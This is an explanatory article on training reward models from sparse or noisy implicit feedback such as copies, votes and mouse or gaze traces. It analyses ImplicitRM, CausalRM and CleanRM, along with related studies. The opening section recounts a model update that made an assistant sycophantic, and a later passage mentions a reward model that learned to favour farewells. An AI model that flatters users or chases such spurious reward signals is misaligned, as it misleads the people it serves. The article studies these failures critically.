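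According to the post, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

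The account does not establish that missing feedback was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and did not publish how it treated answers without a vote. If most users like flattery when they read it, the model would have learned to flatter even if every user had voted. Missing votes would have made the flattery worse only if flattered users were more likely to vote than users who got a plain answer they liked just as much.

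### How ImplicitRM divides up silence

ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues developed for copied answers, tries to separate whether a user likes an answer from whether the user acts on it. Neither is observed directly, but the user copies the answer when both are true. One small neural network estimates s, the chance that a user likes the answer, and another estimates a, the chance that a user acts on an answer of that kind. Both take their input from a language model that stays fixed.

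Each round of training has three steps. First, the method assigns every answer to the four possible groups. A copied answer belongs entirely to "liked and acts". For an uncopied answer, the probabilities of the other three are

- liked, doesn't act: s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)
- disliked, acts: (1 − s)a / (1 − sa)
- disliked, doesn't act: (1 − s)(1 − a) / (1 − sa).

The denominator is the chance of no copy, so the three values add up to 1. The published formulas also add a tiny constant to each term. The table shows what silence means for two answers that each have a 60% chance of being liked.

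| Group, given no copy | Factual answer, a = 0.9 | Conversational answer, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, doesn't act | 13% | 57% |
| Disliked, acts | 78% | 4% |
| Disliked, doesn't act | 9% | 38% |

Silence is strong evidence against the factual answer and almost none against the conversational one.

Second, the method turns these probabilities into targets. Let t be 1 for a copied answer and the probability of "liked, doesn't act" for an uncopied one. The reward model's loss is the average of

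−t·ln(s) − (1 − t)·ln(1 − s).

The uncopied conversational answer has *t* = 0.57, so it barely lowers the score. If it were treated as an implicit negative, *t* would be 0. The network for *a* has the same kind of loss, with "disliked, acts" in place of "liked, doesn't act".

Third, the method adjusts both networks while holding the targets fixed, then calculates new group probabilities from the improved estimates and starts again.

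### What the simulated tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers. The ratings measure helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted each rating to "liked" or "disliked" and hid some of the likes to imitate users who like an answer but don't copy it. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

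| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as rejection | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabeled loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM, no hidden likes allowed | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, habit estimate frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse propensity weighting did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer. The weighting needs examples of both likes and dislikes, but a log of copied answers contains no dislikes. Wang and colleagues adapted it by treating uncopied answers as disliked, which reintroduced the false negatives.

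ImplicitRM had the highest R² on every dataset, but a rival method for learning from noisy labels had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method was larger when users copied fewer of the answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of those answers and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

The two rows in which Wang and colleagues disabled part of the method don't clearly show which part matters. Ruling out hidden likes sets t to 0 for every uncopied answer, which, as described, makes the reward model's loss identical to the naive model's. Two runs with the same loss should score about the same, but R² on UltraFeedback was 0.45 with hidden likes ruled out and 0.15 for the naive model. Something else, perhaps the learning rate or when training stopped, may therefore account for up to 80% of ImplicitRM's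 lead on that dataset.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models with GRPO. They used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge what share of the two models' answers to harmful requests was safe.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, silence as rejection | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
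| Qwen3 4B, silence as rejection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These are large improvements after only 20 training steps. But "liked" here means that an annotator judged the answer harmless. A real user who asks how to hide a reverse shell from antivirus software will copy the answer that explains it, so training on logs of what real users copy would push the model toward harmful answers.

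### What separates liking from habit?

People copy some kinds of answers far more readily than others, which is the problem that motivated ImplicitRM, but the simulation made every liked answer equally likely to be copied. Standard positive-unlabeled learning methods assume this equal likelihood, which may be why they came fairly close to ImplicitRM.

If the chance of copying is constant, the copy rate already ranks answers correctly. The naive reward model should then rank answers correctly too and get only the level of the scores wrong, which R² penalizes. GRPO would cancel that error because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The safety gains must therefore have come from something other than correcting the order in the data, such as how well each loss works with limited examples.

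In real logs, the chance of copying varies, and the method has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But those probabilities are calculated from s and a, so getting them right requires already knowing what the reward model is supposed to learn.

The log can't supply them because, as with clicks in recommender systems, it reveals only the product of s and a. Suppose users copy 6% of a certain kind of answer. If the current estimates of s and a are 0.6 and 0.1, the average target for s is

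0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.574 = 0.60,

so training leaves s where it is. If the estimates are 0.1 and 0.6, the average target is 0.10, and training leaves that alone too. Any pair whose product is 0.06 is equally stable.

The loss doesn't even determine which network learns which quantity, because the two have the same design and the formulas treat s and a alike. If both started with the same parameters, they would receive the same updates and settle at √0.06, about 0.24. In practice they start from different random values, and the result depends on those values and on which patterns are easy for the networks to learn.

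An arbitrary split can still raise R². If half of the users who like an answer copy it, an answer that everyone likes has a copy rate of 0.5. The naive model predicts 0.5, and an even split predicts √0.5, or 0.71, which is closer to the true value of 1. Because s can't be lower than the product of s and a, any split moves the prediction up, which makes it more accurate when some users who like an answer don't react. The improvement in the table is therefore weak evidence that the method found the real habit.

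The proof also assumes that, once the text is known, a user's habit of copying is independent of whether they like the answer. Violating this assumption does no harm, because in this model a user who dislikes an answer never copies it, so only the habits of satisfied users affect the log. The assumption that every copy signals approval is more serious, because people also copy by accident or to show a colleague a bad answer. Wang and colleagues leave such cases to later work.

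Developers often don't need to separate liking from habit. If users' copying habits depend only on the prompt, copy rates still rank the answers to that prompt correctly. Copy rates can rank answers incorrectly when those habits also depend on the answer. For example, a block of code is easier to copy than an explanation of why the user doesn't need the code, even if users like the explanation more. Correcting for this requires information beyond copy rates, such as ratings for a random sample of answers.

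### Votes that are wrong as well as missing

A reaction can also be false, as when someone taps the wrong button or approves an answer that later turns out to be useless. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines a correction for false reactions with inverse propensity weighting, which accounts for users reacting mostly to answers they feel strongly about.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a related method, give a formula that shows how a noise correction works. Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a negative label, and ν the chance that a bad one gets a positive label. The corrected losses are

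- for a positive label: [(1 − ν) × loss if liked − μ × loss if disliked] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a negative label: [(1 − μ) × loss if disliked − ν × loss if liked] / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.2, a positive label counts 1.14 times as "liked" and −0.14 times as "disliked". A negative label counts 1.29 times as "disliked" and −0.29 times as "liked". A good answer gets a positive label 90% of the time, so on average it counts as "liked".

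0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1

time, and its "disliked" parts cancel.

The same formula applies to silence. Counting silence as rejection is label noise in which ν is 0 and μ is 1 minus the chance that a satisfied user reacts. Substituting these values gives exactly the loss that Saito and colleagues used for unclicked songs. Rare reactions are hard to use because this loss gives each one a large weight. If 60% of Meta's messages pleased their readers and 0.1% got a heart, each heart would have to count about 600 times.

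CausalRM corrects the loss on observed reactions, then weights it. Its average absolute errors on held-out ratings from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF were 0.27, 0.225 and 0.119. Wang, Pan and colleagues report that language models trained with it improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. ImplicitRM's errors on the same three rating datasets were 0.29, 0.20 and 0.11, but comparing them with CausalRM's isn't fair because the two methods start from different kinds of feedback.

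In CausalRM, propensity is the chance that a given response gets feedback. If two users read the same response and only the annoyed one tends to vote, a propensity based on the response is wrong for both of them. Weighting failed for the same reason in the two-style example. This problem doesn't show up in the test datasets because they give each response one fixed rating, while real users can disagree about the same response.

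Like habits, noise rates can't be learned from the votes alone, because many combinations of true opinions and errors produce the same votes. Pan and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels, which a company could get from experts or repeated ratings. A second network estimates μ and ν for each answer, and training adjusts it until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar answers.

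With simulated noise, this raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Using a single error rate for all answers gave an R² of only 0.10 on HelpSteer. The best method without clean labels reached 0.29 and 0.77, so the measured gain from the clean sample was modest. The sample is more useful for letting the developer check the estimates.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to identify what a reward model needs in order to work on new prompts and users. Weighting relies on recorded features explaining any link between satisfaction and voting, and on every kind of response having some chance of feedback. Ordinary chat logs rarely guarantee these conditions.

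Kobalczyk and van der Schaar discuss several problems, including user-specific confounding and causal misidentification. Confounding occurs when something about the users affects both the prompts they write and the reactions they give. Lonely users, for example, may both seek companionship and send more hearts. Misidentification occurs when a model learns a feature that merely accompanies approval, as Meta's reward model did with "bye". Because developers can't rule out such errors from logs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions in data collection. Meta could have added a farewell to a random half of its answers and checked whether the same users came back more often.

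### Mouse movements and gaze

Another approach is to look for signals that nearly every user produces. Chang and colleagues recorded people's mouse movements and, through ordinary webcams, their eye movements as they read chatbots' answers. The final dataset covers 59 paid online workers, who picked unfamiliar topics and asked at least three questions about each. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, they compared two answers side by side and had to state a preference before asking the next question.

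The researchers trained a classifier to predict the preferences from features such as how far into each answer a worker read and for how long. They then used its predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. The table's last column shows how much DPO raised the models' scores, which an AI judge gave on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Information used to predict preferences | Accuracy | Gain after training |
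|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and answer length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and answer length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and answer length | 64% | 0.19 |

Guessing would predict the workers' preferences correctly 50% of the time, so even the best predictor is weak. The text alone was almost useless, partly because all the answers came from good chatbots and the workers didn't know the topics well. Large language models did no better at predicting the preferences. Mouse activity was most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll through them and tended to read further into the ones they liked.

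The 64% may be slightly too high because Chang and colleagues chose their 50 best features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to measure accuracy. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

Training on the workers' stated preferences gave a gain of only 0.11, less than a third of the gain from training on predictions based on the mouse. But the researchers used a different version of DPO for each. The version for the predictions gave more weight to those made with more confidence, which wasn't possible for the stated preferences because they had no confidence level. The result therefore doesn't show that a mouse trail is better evidence than a person's own answer.

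Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly better but the trained models worse, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the webcam data. They also had people rate some of the answers. Training on mouse and gaze data raised these ratings by 0.38 points, while training on the text-based predictions lowered them by 0.41 points, even though the AI judge's scores had improved equally in both cases.

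Mouse movements can stand in for a missing vote, but they need interpreting. Chang and colleagues could interpret them because they had a preference for every answer. A company would need to collect preferences from a sample of its own users, whose reading habits may differ from those of workers paid to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. People who use a chatbot on a phone have no mouse, so their feedback would still be missing. Tracking pointers or eyes without clear consent also invades users' privacy, a risk that Chang and colleagues acknowledge.
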